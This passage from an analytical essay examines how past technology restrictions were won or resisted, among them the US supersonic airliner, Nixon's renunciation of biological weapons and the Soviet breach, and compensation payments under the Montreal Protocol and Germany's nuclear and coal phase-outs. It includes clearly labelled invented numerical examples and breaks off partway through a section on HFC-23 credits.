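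The two explanations also overlap, because environmental limits made the aircraft less profitable. Its engines would have been far noisier at the side of the runway than those of existing jets. Leo Beranek, an acoustics expert who supported the SST, estimated that quieter engines would add nearly 50,000 pounds to the aircraft's weight, about as much as its payload of passengers and baggage. Supporters said the government would recover its investment after 300 sales, but a noisy aircraft that could not fly supersonically over land would be harder to sell. Senator Hugh Scott, a supporter, thought each concession to environmental complaints had made the economics worse.

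By March 1971 the administration was arguing that two prototypes could do no harm and would help answer the environmental questions. Nixon promised that production would not begin until those questions were answered satisfactorily. But two aircraft flying for 100 hours could not show what a fleet of 500 would do to the stratosphere. The royalties that were supposed to repay the taxpayer depended on production, which was still in doubt. Supporters also argued that stopping would waste the $800 million already spent. The economist Paul Samuelson objected that the same reasoning would make an even stronger case for continuing once the government had spent $1,800 million.

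### Would Boeing and the airlines have paid?

Boeing and General Electric had accepted the programme on the understanding that the public would pay 90 per cent. Garwin's group warned in 1969 that preparing for production could cost $3 billion to $5 billion more than the prototypes, and noted little private enthusiasm for paying. According to the Congressional Record (1971), one congressman who had supported the programme told the House that loopholes in the contracts could cost the public its entire $1.3 billion.

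The airlines' reservations for the aircraft are weak evidence of demand. Pan American and Trans World Airlines, the two most enthusiastic American carriers, paid $100,000 for each of their early reservations. By the end of the programme the estimated price of an aircraft was nearly $40 million, so each deposit was about 0.25 per cent of the price. Air travel was slumping, and HistoryNet reports that many airline executives had decided they could not afford the aircraft. It also reports that Boeing and General Electric had doubts.

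Yet industry lobbied for the public money until the end. An invented example shows why a company might do this and still refuse to fund the project itself. Suppose an aircraft costs $1,000 million to develop and its maker expects to earn $600 million from selling it. If the government pays 90 per cent of the development cost, the maker spends $100 million and comes out $500 million ahead. If the maker pays for everything, it loses $400 million.

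Between the Senate vote in March and the House's attempt to revive the programme, Boeing laid off more than 5,000 workers, broke up its design team and closed the Seattle factory where it had been building the prototype, Time reported that May. Boeing may have had no choice. Its president said 25 years later that the company had come within "an eyelash of bankruptcy" in those years.

Withdrawing public money can therefore work like a ban when nobody else will pay. It requires no inspectors, and the recipient cannot evade it. But it would not have stopped a company that expected to profit from the aircraft without subsidy, and it did not stop foreign governments from funding their own.

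### Defeated beneficiaries

Most of the beneficiaries did not consent to the end of the programme. On the day of the Senate's decision in March, Nixon called it "both distressing and disappointing", and in May he supported the attempt to revive the programme. The unions and the senators from Washington state fought for the money until they lost.

The airlines came closest to acceptance, since many had lost interest before the vote, but they had not asked Congress to stop the programme. Najeeb Halaby, who had run the FAA when the programme began, later concluded that an American SST would have been "a financial disaster for all concerned". He changed his mind after the defeat, so his conclusion is little evidence of whether anybody consented in 1971.

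The government compensated the companies that lost out. On the day it rejected the revival, the Senate voted 92 to 3 to approve termination payments to the manufacturers and airlines that had invested, according to The Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971). These were not side payments in the sense used here, because Congress had already won and did not need to buy anyone's agreement.

### Layoffs, Concorde and the ban on supersonic flight

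Estimates of the job losses vary with what they include. HistoryLink counts 7,500 layoffs at Boeing, and HistoryNet 13,000 across the aerospace industry. The programme's closure hurt Seattle, but the city's slump had begun well before and was due more to falling orders for other aircraft.

Britain and France continued with Concorde. Mary Goldring, an editor at *The Economist*, told the Joint Economic Committee in 1970 that Britain would have left the project years earlier if it had considered only the cost. It stayed because of its treaty with France, 60,000 jobs and the embarrassment of withdrawing. Nearly all the world's airlines turned Concorde down as unprofitable. Air France and British Airways flew a small fleet until 2003.

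The FAA's ban on civil supersonic flight over land took effect in 1973. Unlike the vote to end Boeing's funding, it applied to foreign aircraft as well as American ones. It probably met little resistance in the United States because no American manufacturer still had a supersonic airliner to protect.

New companies, including Boom Supersonic, later began to develop supersonic airliners, and on 6 June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on civil supersonic flight over land. The agency published its proposal on 2 July 2026. Beveridge & Diamond's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026) quotes the agency calling the ban "outdated". The proposal would allow civil aircraft to fly faster than sound over land if the boom at the surface did not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot, about a twelfth of the average in the Oklahoma City tests. Pilots might meet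 the limit by flying only a little faster than sound, at heights where the atmosphere bends the shock wave upwards before it reaches the ground. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the FAA relied partly on manufacturers' statements that this would work.

The public could comment on the proposal until 17 August 2026. That month Congress was also considering the Supersonic Aviation Modernization Act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). The aircraft that Congress stopped in 1971 would have produced a boom in cruise about eighteen times the proposed limit.

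## Biological weapons: an American renunciation and a Soviet breach

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. The decision was his own, unlike the end of the supersonic airliner, which Congress stopped against his wishes sixteen months later. No treaty required him to give up the weapons, and no other state had promised anything in return. In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to ban them worldwide. The Soviet Union then secretly enlarged its own programme.

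### The programme and its defenders

The American programme began in 1942. Its scientists worked mainly at Fort Detrick in Maryland, and its main production centre was Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. The Army's Chemical Corps had built up the programme and had the most to lose from its closure. Others had an interest too. *Preventing a Biological Arms Race* (Wright, 1990) describes a large system of laboratories, test sites and plants for chemical and biological weapons, with many ties to civilian institutions. The CIA had worked with Fort Detrick since 1952.

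The programme's official purpose was deterrence. In 1966 the Secretary of Defense wrote that the ability to use such weapons could discourage an enemy from using them first. But no president had settled when the United States itself might use them. A 1959 policy allowed their use wherever it would make the armed forces more effective, but the government withdrew that policy in 1963 and did not replace it. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), a report for the National Security Council, found that no document set out national policy "comprehensively or definitively".

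The programme was also small, at $36.4 million a year, compared with the $172 million the Defense Department was requesting for chemical warfare. The department had cut biological research from a peak of $39 million in 1964 to about $30 million, and it had little equipment for delivering the weapons in a war. In August 1969 it stopped replenishing the stocks, pending a decision by the President. The programme was therefore marginal to the department, as CFCs were to DuPont.

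### The review of 1969

The Department of Defense, which owned the weapons, requested the review. On 30 April 1969 Melvin Laird, Nixon's Secretary of Defense, asked Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, for an urgent study of chemical and biological warfare. Laird gave growing criticism as his reason, according to the declassified papers collected in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001).

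Most of that criticism concerned chemicals. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and in March 1968 a nerve gas test in Utah had gone wrong and killed thousands of sheep. Congress held hearings on the transport and disposal of chemical weapons. The Senate Armed Services Committee voted to remove all $16 million for offensive research on chemical and biological weapons, and in August 1969 senators added limits on open-air testing and on buying equipment to deliver the weapons. The restrictions became law on 19 November, six days before Nixon's announcement, according to the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *Annual Review of United States Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970).

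Kissinger ordered the study on 28 May. According to papers listed in the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, the Defense Department was late with its contribution and Kissinger had to extend the deadline to October. Laird told his staff to show him drafts of the department's papers on the main issues and to stop using the term "CBW", which treated chemical and biological warfare as one subject. The National Security Council met on 18 November.

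Agencies disagreed then about biological weapons, and again in early 1970 about toxins. Toxins are poisons made by living things, but chemists may also be able to synthesise them, so officials could classify them as either biological or chemical weapons.

| | Biological weapons, 1969 | Toxins, early 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | Opposed the plan to curb them | Keep the option to make and stockpile them by any method |
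| Secretary of Defense | Keep research only, for defence and to guard against technological surprise | Keep a research programme on making them chemically |
| State Department | Support the Secretary of Defense | Renounce them entirely |
| President's science advisers | Renounce them and destroy the stocks | Their member Lee DuBridge agreed with classing toxins as chemicals |

The science advisers took the most sweeping position in 1969. DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, wrote to Kissinger in October to support their recommendations and urged him to publicise any decision widely. He thought years of inconsistent policy had left the public too sceptical to believe a quiet announcement.

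The Joint Chiefs' resistance is less well documented. *The Ban on Biological Weapons* (Ramsden, 1971), an Army major's thesis, cites a newspaper report that Laird admitted having to overcome the military chiefs' opposition. Laird explained that anyone who looked only at the military side would see things differently from someone who also considered the politics.

### Matthew Meselson

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had been arguing against the programme for six years. In the summer of 1963, while working temporarily at the new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, he visited Fort Detrick, where a colonel told him that biological weapons would be cheaper than nuclear ones. Meselson concluded that this was the best reason to get rid of them. Most countries could not afford nuclear weapons, so a cheap weapon of comparable power would help everyone except the United States and the few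 other nuclear states.

Meselson wrote papers on this within the agency, but little happened. He later helped organise a petition to President Johnson that some 5,000 scientists signed. He also had lunch at Harvard with Kissinger, whose office was next to Meselson's laboratory. After Nixon appointed Kissinger, the two men ran into each other at Boston airport, and Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing". Meselson offered to write him some papers.

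Meselson told this story at 94, in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*. He also recalled giving Kissinger *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly organism from space, which Kissinger passed to Nixon. The declassified documents do confirm that the study began with Laird and the science advisers reached the same conclusion as Meselson. Meselson's papers may have strengthened Kissinger's case without starting the process.

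Meselson's influence on the toxin decision is easier to trace. The Harvard collection *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969*, in the Meselson CBW Archive, lists his paper *What Policy for Toxins?* among its key documents. Kissinger had recommended a compromise that would have banned toxins made by living organisms but allowed those made by chemists. The paper included a section on the President's credibility, which quoted a newspaper editorial asking how Nixon could renounce nerve gas and then accept botulism. According to Meselson, Kissinger later told him that this was the only part that mattered to Nixon, who had just received worldwide praise for renouncing biological weapons and did not want to defend an exception for toxins.

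### What Nixon decided

On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced all methods of biological warfare, whether they killed or only disabled people. He limited future research to defence and told Laird to propose how to destroy the stocks. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which set out the order, opens by abolishing the term "CBW". Nixon also supported a British proposal for a treaty against biological weapons and agreed to ask the Senate to approve the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which forbids the use of chemical and biological weapons in war and which the United States had never ratified.

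On 14 February 1970 Nixon extended the ban to toxins, however they were made. Western governments praised the first decision, and 35 of the 43 Republican senators signed a letter welcoming it. The Soviet Union welcomed it too, but said Nixon had given in to public pressure.

### Why he gave them up

Neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentions the decision in his memoirs, and Wright considers the precise reasons for it unclear. Officials and historians have suggested five reasons, and all five could have played a part.

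**Nuclear deterrence.** The United States could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons, so it did not need biological weapons to deter one. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled him saying much the same in private. Britain had abandoned its offensive work in the 1950s, after it acquired nuclear weapons. But the United States had held nuclear weapons since 1945 and kept enlarging its biological programme into the 1960s, so deterrence alone does not explain why Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969.

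**Doubtful military use.** Diseases take time to develop, so biological weapons were no help to a commander who needed quick results. Nor could anyone be sure of confining them to the target. Ramsden reports that the National Security Council judged them useful mainly for a first strike and poor for retaliation. He thinks this was the overriding reason for the renunciation. The Council's judgement contradicted the programme's defenders, who had justified it as a means of retaliation.

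Jonathan Tucker disputes part of this in *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2000), a review of Ed Regis's history of the programme. Nixon said publicly that the weapons were unpredictable and might be uncontrollable, but Tucker calls these reasons "demonstrably false" because the Army's own trials had shown otherwise. Even a weapon that worked as designed, however, could have been of little use to a government that did not intend to use it first.

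**The danger of a cheap weapon.** Meselson's argument had spread by 1969. In October of that year, Han Swyter, a former Defense Department adviser, told a National Academy of Sciences symposium that the spread of chemical and biological weapons would erode the advantages of America's nuclear and conventional forces. Officials also told the National Security Council that even a state with limited industry could cheaply acquire a crude capability. Wright thinks this argument may have been decisive, and Tucker also finds it plausible. In Tucker's account, Nixon was misleadingly telling governments that might have found the weapons very useful that they were not worth having.

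The timing is again hard to explain. Meselson had been making this case since 1963, and no president had acted on it. DuPont likewise had an interest in selling substitutes for years before that interest changed its policy.

**Protest.** Public pressure is the explanation that best fits the dates. Congress was cutting the money, and the United Nations was debating American conduct in Vietnam. Charles Yost, the American ambassador to the United Nations, warned Kissinger that his delegation would be in "considerable difficulties" without a settled policy. Nixon also had politics in mind. The day after the announcement, he had Kissinger brief the White House staff to make the point that President Johnson could not have achieved this. Protest explains the review, but the protest was mainly about chemicals, so it does not explain why Nixon gave up biological weapons.

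**Keeping herbicides and tear gas.** Wright and Tucker both suggest that Nixon offered critics the weapons he valued least in order to protect the ones he was using. The budget supports this view. For the year to June 1970, the Defense Department requested $67 million to buy tear gas, related weapons and herbicides, almost twice the cost of the whole biological programme, and no money to buy lethal chemicals.

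The alternatives available in 1969 help to explain Nixon's choice. Sweden proposed a United Nations resolution declaring that the Geneva Protocol already forbade all chemical agents aimed at people, animals or plants. Only the United States, Australia and Portugal voted against it. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted a single treaty banning both chemical and biological weapons. Either would have threatened the administration with restrictions on chemical agents, whereas the British proposal covered only biological weapons. By accepting the British plan, Nixon improved his chances of keeping chemicals out of any treaty. Laird's insistence on treating chemical and biological weapons separately served the same purpose.

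The effort to protect herbicides and tear gas succeeded only temporarily. In July 1970 Kissinger advised Nixon to tell the Senate that the Protocol did not cover them, but to leave this out of the formal ratification, where it might provoke opposition. The Office of the Historian notes that the Senate ratified neither the Protocol nor the new treaty during Nixon's first term. It approved both in December 1974, after the Ford administration had promised to give up most first use of herbicides and tear gas in war. By then American troops had left Vietnam, so the administration was giving up much less than it would have in 1969.

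### Chemical weapons, which the United States kept

Nixon reaffirmed that the United States would not be the first to use lethal chemical weapons and extended the promise to incapacitating ones. But he kept about 30,000 tons of chemical agents and the right to retaliate with them.

American officials saw a clearer threat from Soviet chemical weapons than from Soviet biological ones. They believed that Soviet plans for a general nuclear war would put chemical warheads on about a third of the missiles and rockets available to ground forces. They described the Soviet stockpile as large, although the State Department thought the evidence too thin to judge its size. Chemical weapons act quickly, and soldiers fighting in protective suits are slower and clumsier, so a commander whose own troops had to wear them might want to force the enemy to wear them too. The Army was also developing new chemical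 munitions that would be safer to store.

Officials admitted that their intelligence on Soviet biological weapons was "much less firm". They thought that the Soviet Union had everything it needed to build an offensive capability, but expected the Soviets' own vulnerability to discourage them from attacking first. So the United States gave up its biological weapons while knowing little about the Soviet ones, and kept its chemical weapons to match a known Soviet threat.

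The United States went further than Nixon's promise on chemical weapons, making none between 1969 and December 1987. It then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, whose inspectors can check members' factories and watch members destroy their stocks. Companies helped write those rules. Meselson recalls that Monsanto and DuPont each released staff to work on the negotiations, partly to improve the chemical industry's reputation and partly to make sure that inspections would not harm the industry.

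### What became of the programme

In July 1970 Laird told Nixon how his department would destroy the stocks. He also planned to halve spending on biological research from about $20 million a year to $10 million, and to transfer the Army's main laboratories at Fort Detrick and the plant at Pine Bluff to the Department of Health, Education and Welfare. Nixon had the Detrick laboratories turned into a cancer research centre, and the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012) lists this conversion among his achievements. The Pine Bluff plant became a federal toxicology centre.

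Many people kept their careers. The Army kept medical defence research at Fort Detrick, now under its Surgeon General, and the Department of Agriculture took over the work on crop diseases. Bill Patrick, who had led product development for the weapons programme, stayed on to do defensive work, according to *Germs* (2001) by Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad. These arrangements probably made the closure easier to carry out, but they were not side payments, because there is no sign Nixon offered them in exchange for anyone's consent. Like the termination payments to Boeing, they came after the decision.

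The military obeyed the order without accepting it. Ramsden found no publicised military opposition after the announcement, but serving officers do not usually campaign against a president's order. Weeks later, the Joint Chiefs argued for keeping toxins, though they saw promise in only one of the toxins in the American stockpile. Meselson thought they simply disliked the precedent of giving anything up. The Chemical Corps declined for several years, and in 1973 the Army proposed abolishing it, partly because the biological programme had ended. Congress did not agree, and the Army later rebuilt the corps to defend against Soviet chemical weapons.

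In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church found that the CIA had kept a small stock of toxins and biological agents despite Nixon's orders. The President had been unable to ensure compliance even within his own government.

### A treaty without inspectors

Nixon's decision removed one obstacle to a treaty. Britain had proposed a convention on biological weapons in July 1969, but negotiators in Geneva were still deadlocked over whether chemical weapons should be included. In the spring of 1971 the Soviet Union gave way and presented its own draft covering only biological weapons. Wright thinks the American renunciation may have played an important part in this change, since it suggested that the United States was serious about disarmament.

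Negotiators finished the Biological Weapons Convention that September. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force in 1975. It was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons of mass destruction. Members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and to destroy any they have.

The convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union, like the other permanent members, had a veto. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments could count tonnes of CFCs and cut off trade. They have much less to count in a biological programme, because the same laboratory can work on vaccines or weapons. The convention therefore permits work that has a protective or peaceful purpose. Nixon's order did too, and even allowed research into offensive methods if defence required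 it. Wright points out that such a rule depends on the motive for research and not its product, which leaves a grey area that outsiders cannot easily inspect. States that agreed to limit AI would have similar trouble verifying one another's compliance.

Governments spent much of the 1990s negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the result in July 2001. According to Wampler, the administration doubted that inspectors could detect cheating and feared that they would expose defensive research and commercial secrets. Inspections would have covered American drug companies, although biological weapons had never been their business. Meselson blames the companies' trade association, which he says opposed visits to drug factories without consulting the chief executives. After the American delegation had withdrawn, the head of Merck, one of the largest drug companies, told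 him that he would have welcomed inspectors because Merck's valuable secrets were in its research laboratories, not its plants.

### The Soviet breach

The Soviet programme began in 1928, before the American one. After the Soviet Union signed the convention, its leaders expanded the work and hid much of it in Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to be a civilian drug maker. It employed tens of thousands of people at its height, far more than any other country's programme.

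In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak but could not prove it, and the treaty gave them no right to visit the city. Meselson considered the Soviet explanation plausible in the 1980s, but in the 1990s he led a team of scientists who went to Sverdlovsk and traced the deaths to the military site.

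Outsiders learned the scale of the programme from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989, and Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, left for the United States in 1992. That year President Yeltsin acknowledged that the work had continued in violation of the treaty. Russia, Britain and the United States arranged visits to one another's sites, but these soon stopped.

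Soviet leaders may have assumed that the Americans were cheating as well. Wampler lists some grounds for suspicion. In 1964 a retired American general who had run the programme said publicly that biological weapons could stop a Soviet invasion of Europe. The United States continued some defensive research in secret, and the CIA's hidden stock became public in 1975. The 1975 disclosure can hardly account for the original decision to expand, which came earlier, but it may have helped Soviet officials to justify continuing. They also faced little of the pressure that had moved Nixon, since no legislature could cut the programme's funding and no scientist like Meselson could organise a petition against it.

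The Soviet Union endorsed the treaty in public but violated it wherever it expected nobody to look. By the test that distinguished the oil companies' support for methane rules from what they believed, it never accepted the restriction.

### Did American restraint fail?

Regis calls Nixon's decision naive and "one of the grandest failures in recent political history", because the Soviet Union and others continued their programmes. Tucker replies that many more states would probably have sought biological weapons if the United States had kept its own and so made them respectable. Both claims are hard to test. Iraq and South Africa later started programmes despite the American example, but any government it discouraged would have left little evidence.

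Regis's complaint assumes that keeping the arsenal would have restrained the Soviet Union. The arsenal had not done so before 1969, when both countries had programmes. The renunciation did not stop the Soviet work either, but it could still be worthwhile.

As an invented example, suppose that renouncing biological weapons makes other states less likely to acquire them, and that this is worth 4 units to the state that renounces. That state also loses whatever safety its own arsenal provided. The size of the loss depends on what its rival does and on whether the renouncing state has nuclear weapons to fall back on.

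| Safety lost by giving up the arsenal | Rival gives up its weapons | Rival secretly keeps them |
|---|---|---|
| State with nuclear weapons | 1 | 2 |
| State without them | 3 | 20 |

The nuclear state gains 4 by renouncing the weapons and loses at most 2, so it should renounce them whatever its rival does. The other state's expected loss is 20q + 3(1 − q), or 3 + 17q, where q is the chance that its rival cheats. That is less than the gain of 4 only if q is below 1/17, or about 6 per cent. The state would have to be about 94 per cent sure that its rival had disarmed, and it could hardly be that sure without inspections.

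The United States was in the first position. It had nuclear weapons as a substitute for biological ones, and it kept its chemical weapons and defensive research. It could therefore give up biological weapons without trusting the Soviet Union, and it did not rebuild them when it learned of the breach two decades later. The example depends on the value of 4. If American restraint discouraged nobody, the renunciation brought only a modest saving and some goodwill, with a small loss of safety.

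The renunciation also carried a risk not shown in the table. In 1969 the United States had no system for detecting a biological attack and no effective protection against a large one, and it then halved the research that might have provided them. In their first annual review, officials recommended better intelligence on Soviet and Chinese programmes because what they had was inadequate. Nuclear retaliation works only against an enemy that can be identified, and a disease released in secret might have looked like a natural epidemic.

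## Payments that bought consent

The United States paid nobody to renounce biological weapons, and Boeing received its termination payments only after Congress had stopped the supersonic airliner. In other cases, those who profited from a technology received a side payment before it was restricted. Setting the amount requires an estimate of how much the recipients would lose, and they know the most about that loss and have a reason to exaggerate it.

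### The Multilateral Fund

By 1990 most developing countries had not joined the Montreal Protocol. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) lists Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela as the only major CFC users in the developing world that had. Rich countries had caused nearly all the damage to the ozone layer, and poorer ones wanted cheap refrigerants for the industries they were starting to build. Apart from the ten-year delay, the treaty offered them only vague promises of money and technology.

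India and China could withstand the treaty's trade limits more easily than most countries because they made CFCs themselves, and they might have supplied other countries outside the treaty. Forecasters at the time expected the two to use a third of the world's CFCs by 2008. India also worried about depending on foreign companies for substitutes, while industrial countries worried about protecting patents, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024).

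In London in June 1990, industrial countries promised to pay the "agreed incremental costs" that developing countries would face in giving up the chemicals. The new Multilateral Fund had $160 million for its first three years, and donors pledged another $80 million if China and India joined. The United States had at first opposed the fund for fear that poorer countries would expect the same for other environmental problems, so the negotiators stated that it set no precedent. Donors and recipients have equal numbers of seats on the fund's executive committee, and a vote passes only with a majority of each group. China joined the amended treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

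Incremental cost means the extra cost of doing without the chemical. The fund pays for new equipment, trials, training and licence fees, and for a limited time it covers the higher price of substitutes. It deducts savings, improvements that the factory would have wanted anyway, and a share of the cost that matches any ownership by companies from rich countries. Here is the calculation for an invented refrigerator factory that uses 100 tonnes of CFCs a year and is 40 per cent foreign-owned:

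| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| New equipment, trials and training | $1,200,000 |
| Less extra capacity that the factory wanted anyway | −$200,000 |
| Plus the higher price of substitutes for six months, at $300,000 a year | +$150,000 |
| Incremental cost | $1,150,000 |
| Less the foreign owner's 40 per cent | −$460,000 |
| Grant | $690,000 |

The grant comes to $6.90 for each kilogram of annual CFC use. The fund also set a ceiling for each industry. The ceiling for household refrigerators was $13.76 a kilogram, so this factory would qualify. If the estimates are right, its local owners would be roughly as well off as before.

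By the end of 2025, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*, donors had pledged $5.14 billion, and the fund had approved $4.49 billion in spending and paid out $3.90 billion. The fund counts 510,094 tonnes of production and consumption ended, with each chemical weighted by the damage it does to ozone. The approved spending comes to about $8,800 a tonne, although some of it was for government ozone offices and newer work on HFCs. The fund's published three-year budgets total about $6.2 billion, more than donors pledged, probably because they include unspent money carried over from earlier periods.

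The hazard has fallen as developing countries have officially ended their use of CFCs and halons, and they should phase out HCFCs by 2030. The main known breach came to light in 2018, when scientists reported rising emissions of CFC-11, which the treaty had banned worldwide since 2010. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a British campaign group, traced the emissions to illegal production and use in China.

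Money remains a point of dispute. An expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for 2027 to 2029, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* reported during the negotiations. In November 2026 governments settled on $695 million, 41 to 57 per cent of that estimate. Only $360 million is new money, and the rest is carried over, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which serves the treaty. Countries that joined partly for the money may act more slowly when there is less of it. In 1999 Malaysia warned that it would have to delay its CFC phase-out until it received more funding.

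### Germany's nuclear settlement

The German government paid its nuclear companies in 2021, ten years after parliament had set the dates on which their reactors would close. An agreement with the companies that became law in 2002 had given each reactor a quota of electricity it could still generate, with no fixed closing date. In December 2010 a new government added an average of twelve years to the reactors' operating lives. After the Fukushima accident in Japan three months later, parliament cancelled the extra years and required the last reactors to close by the end of 2022.

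The companies sued. The Federal Constitutional Court's *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016) upheld the exit and held that it was not an expropriation, since the state had acquired nothing. The companies had no claim for the twelve cancelled years, which the legislature had granted for political reasons and withdrawn before operators could adapt to them. But the state had to address the 2002 quotas that two companies could no longer use up, which had been compensation for the original exit. It also had to address investments companies had made between December 2010 and March 2011 in reliance on the extension.

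In 2018 the German parliament passed a law offering compensation that officials expected to cost up to €1 billion. The law was to take effect once the European Commission approved it or gave a binding statement that approval was unnecessary, but Germany received only an informal letter. The Federal Constitutional Court held in its *Order of the First Senate of 29 September 2020* (2020) that the law had never come into force and would have been inadequate anyway.

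The government then negotiated payments totalling about €2.43 billion. Clean Energy Wire's *German govt decides amended nuclear law, settles disputes with plant operators* lists €1,425 million for the Swedish state company Vattenfall, €880 million for RWE, €80 million for EnBW and €42.5 million for E.ON. About €2.3 billion of the total was for electricity that Vattenfall and RWE could no longer generate. At the agreed rate of €33.22 a megawatt-hour, that covers about 69 million megawatt-hours, or some six years' output from one large reactor. In return the companies dropped all their lawsuits, and Vattenfall gave up an international arbitration claim, as Nuclear Engineering International reported.

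The settlement therefore bought an end to litigation. The companies had already lost on the phaseout itself, and World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout* quotes the government saying that the deal had "no consequences" for it. By then E.ON's chief executive thought that no business-minded company would invest in nuclear power, so the companies had little reason to keep resisting the phaseout.

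Germany's last reactors closed in April 2023, a few months late because of a gas shortage. That ended the risk of a reactor accident in the country, but the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that coal replaced much of the nuclear power lost during the phase-out and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

### Lignite: paying before the plants close

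The government agreed in advance on compensation for lignite, a cheap and very polluting brown coal. The law requires Germany to stop generating power from coal by 2038 and entitles the two main lignite companies to €4.35 billion for closing early, with €2.6 billion for RWE in the Rhineland and €1.75 billion for LEAG in the east. The nuclear dispute made a settlement attractive. Lexxion's *The European Commission's opening decision in the German lignite phase-out case* argues that any assessment of the payments should consider what the state might otherwise have had to pay in court.

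The European Union generally forbids governments to subsidise particular companies, so Germany needed the European Commission's consent. Germany notified the Commission of the payments in December 2020, and the Commission opened a formal investigation in 2021. The Commission doubted, among other things, that the companies needed compensation for profits they might have earned far in the future. It approved RWE's payment in December 2023, as DW's *EU approves Germany's payments for early coal exit* (2023) reported, and later approved up to €1.75 billion for LEAG.

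The Commission's doubt matters because a company's loss depends on how long its plant would otherwise have run. Suppose a power station earns €100 million a year and closes in 2030. If it would have run until 2038, the owner loses €800 million. If rising carbon prices would have made it unprofitable by 2032, the owner loses only €200 million, and a government that pays €800 million overpays by €600 million.

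RWE's later conduct suggests that this was a real danger. In 2022 it agreed to leave coal by 2030 instead of 2038 for the same €2.6 billion, although the government let it run some units longer during the gas shortage. LEAG's terms are more careful. About €550 million is for lost earnings, and World Energy reports that the government can adjust that sum for carbon prices, market conditions and the final closing date. The other €1.2 billion or so is for workers and restoring the mines.

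Most of the effect on pollution is still to come. LEAG's plants will close in 2028, 2029, 2035 and 2038, according to Clean Energy Wire. Unlike the nuclear companies, the lignite companies consented to their closure dates, but they knew that a law would end coal power in any case.

### A share of the seal catch

Northern fur seals breed on a few islands and spend the rest of the year at sea. In the late nineteenth century the United States and Russia owned the main breeding islands and killed seals there for their skins. Crews on schooners, mostly from Canada and Japan, shot them in open water. Many wounded seals sank before the crews could reach them, and many of those killed were females, whose pups then starved on land. Hunters on the islands could instead choose young males that the herd could spare. The herd on the American islands fell from perhaps two million to around 200,000.

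In July 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain, which acted for Canada, signed a treaty that banned sealing at sea in the North Pacific. The United States and Russia each promised 15 per cent of the skins they took on land to Canada and another 15 per cent to Japan. Japan, which had taken a smaller breeding island from Russia, promised 10 per cent of its catch to each of the other three. The United States also paid Britain and Japan $200,000 each in advance, to be deducted from their later shares. All four countries agreed to ban imports of skins taken at sea, which made it harder for ships from other countries to take over the trade.

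An invented example shows why both sides could gain. Suppose a skin sells for $30 and a schooner spends $25 to bring one home. A Canadian fleet that lands 4,000 skins makes a profit of $20,000. If the Americans take 10,000 skins on land, Canada's share is 1,500 skins, which are worth $45,000 and need no ships. The Americans keep 7,000 after giving Japan the same share. They are better off if hunting at sea would have reduced their own catch below 7,000.

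In return for their restraint, Canada and Japan received a fixed percentage of the skins taken on land. A larger herd meant a larger land catch and more skins for both countries, so they too had a reason to let the seals recover. Because the percentage was fixed, nobody could increase it by building more schooners. Compliance was fairly easy to check, since patrols could see ships hunting and customs officers could inspect skins.

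The herd grew to well over a million by the 1940s. The payment had secured Japan's consent for thirty years, but Japan then withdrew, complaining that the seals were damaging its fisheries, and the treaty lapsed in 1941. In 1957 the same countries, with Canada signing for itself, made a new treaty that again shared the skins.

### Credits for destroying HFC-23

Making HCFC-22, a common refrigerant, also produces a little HFC-23, a waste gas that warms the climate thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. Burning HFC-23 destroys it cheaply. In the 2000s the Clean Development Mechanism, a scheme under the Kyoto climate treaty, let factories in developing countries earn a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent they kept out of the air. Companies and governments in rich countries bought these credits to meet their own emission limits. Nineteen HCFC-22 plants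 joined, most of them in China and India.

The scheme counted a tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Destroying enough of it to earn one credit cost perhaps €0.20, while credits often sold for €10 or more. A plant that ran its process carefully could keep HFC-23 to about 1.5 per cent of its output, and one that did not might produce 3 per cent. For each tonne of HCFC-22, the difference looked like this:

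| | 1.5 per cent waste | 3 per cent waste |
|---|---|---|
| HFC-23 produced and destroyed | 15 kg | 30 kg |
| Credits earned | 175.5 | 351 |
| Income at €10 a credit | €1,755 | €3,510 |
| Cost of destruction | €35 | €70 |
| Profit from the waste gas | €1,720 | €3,440 |

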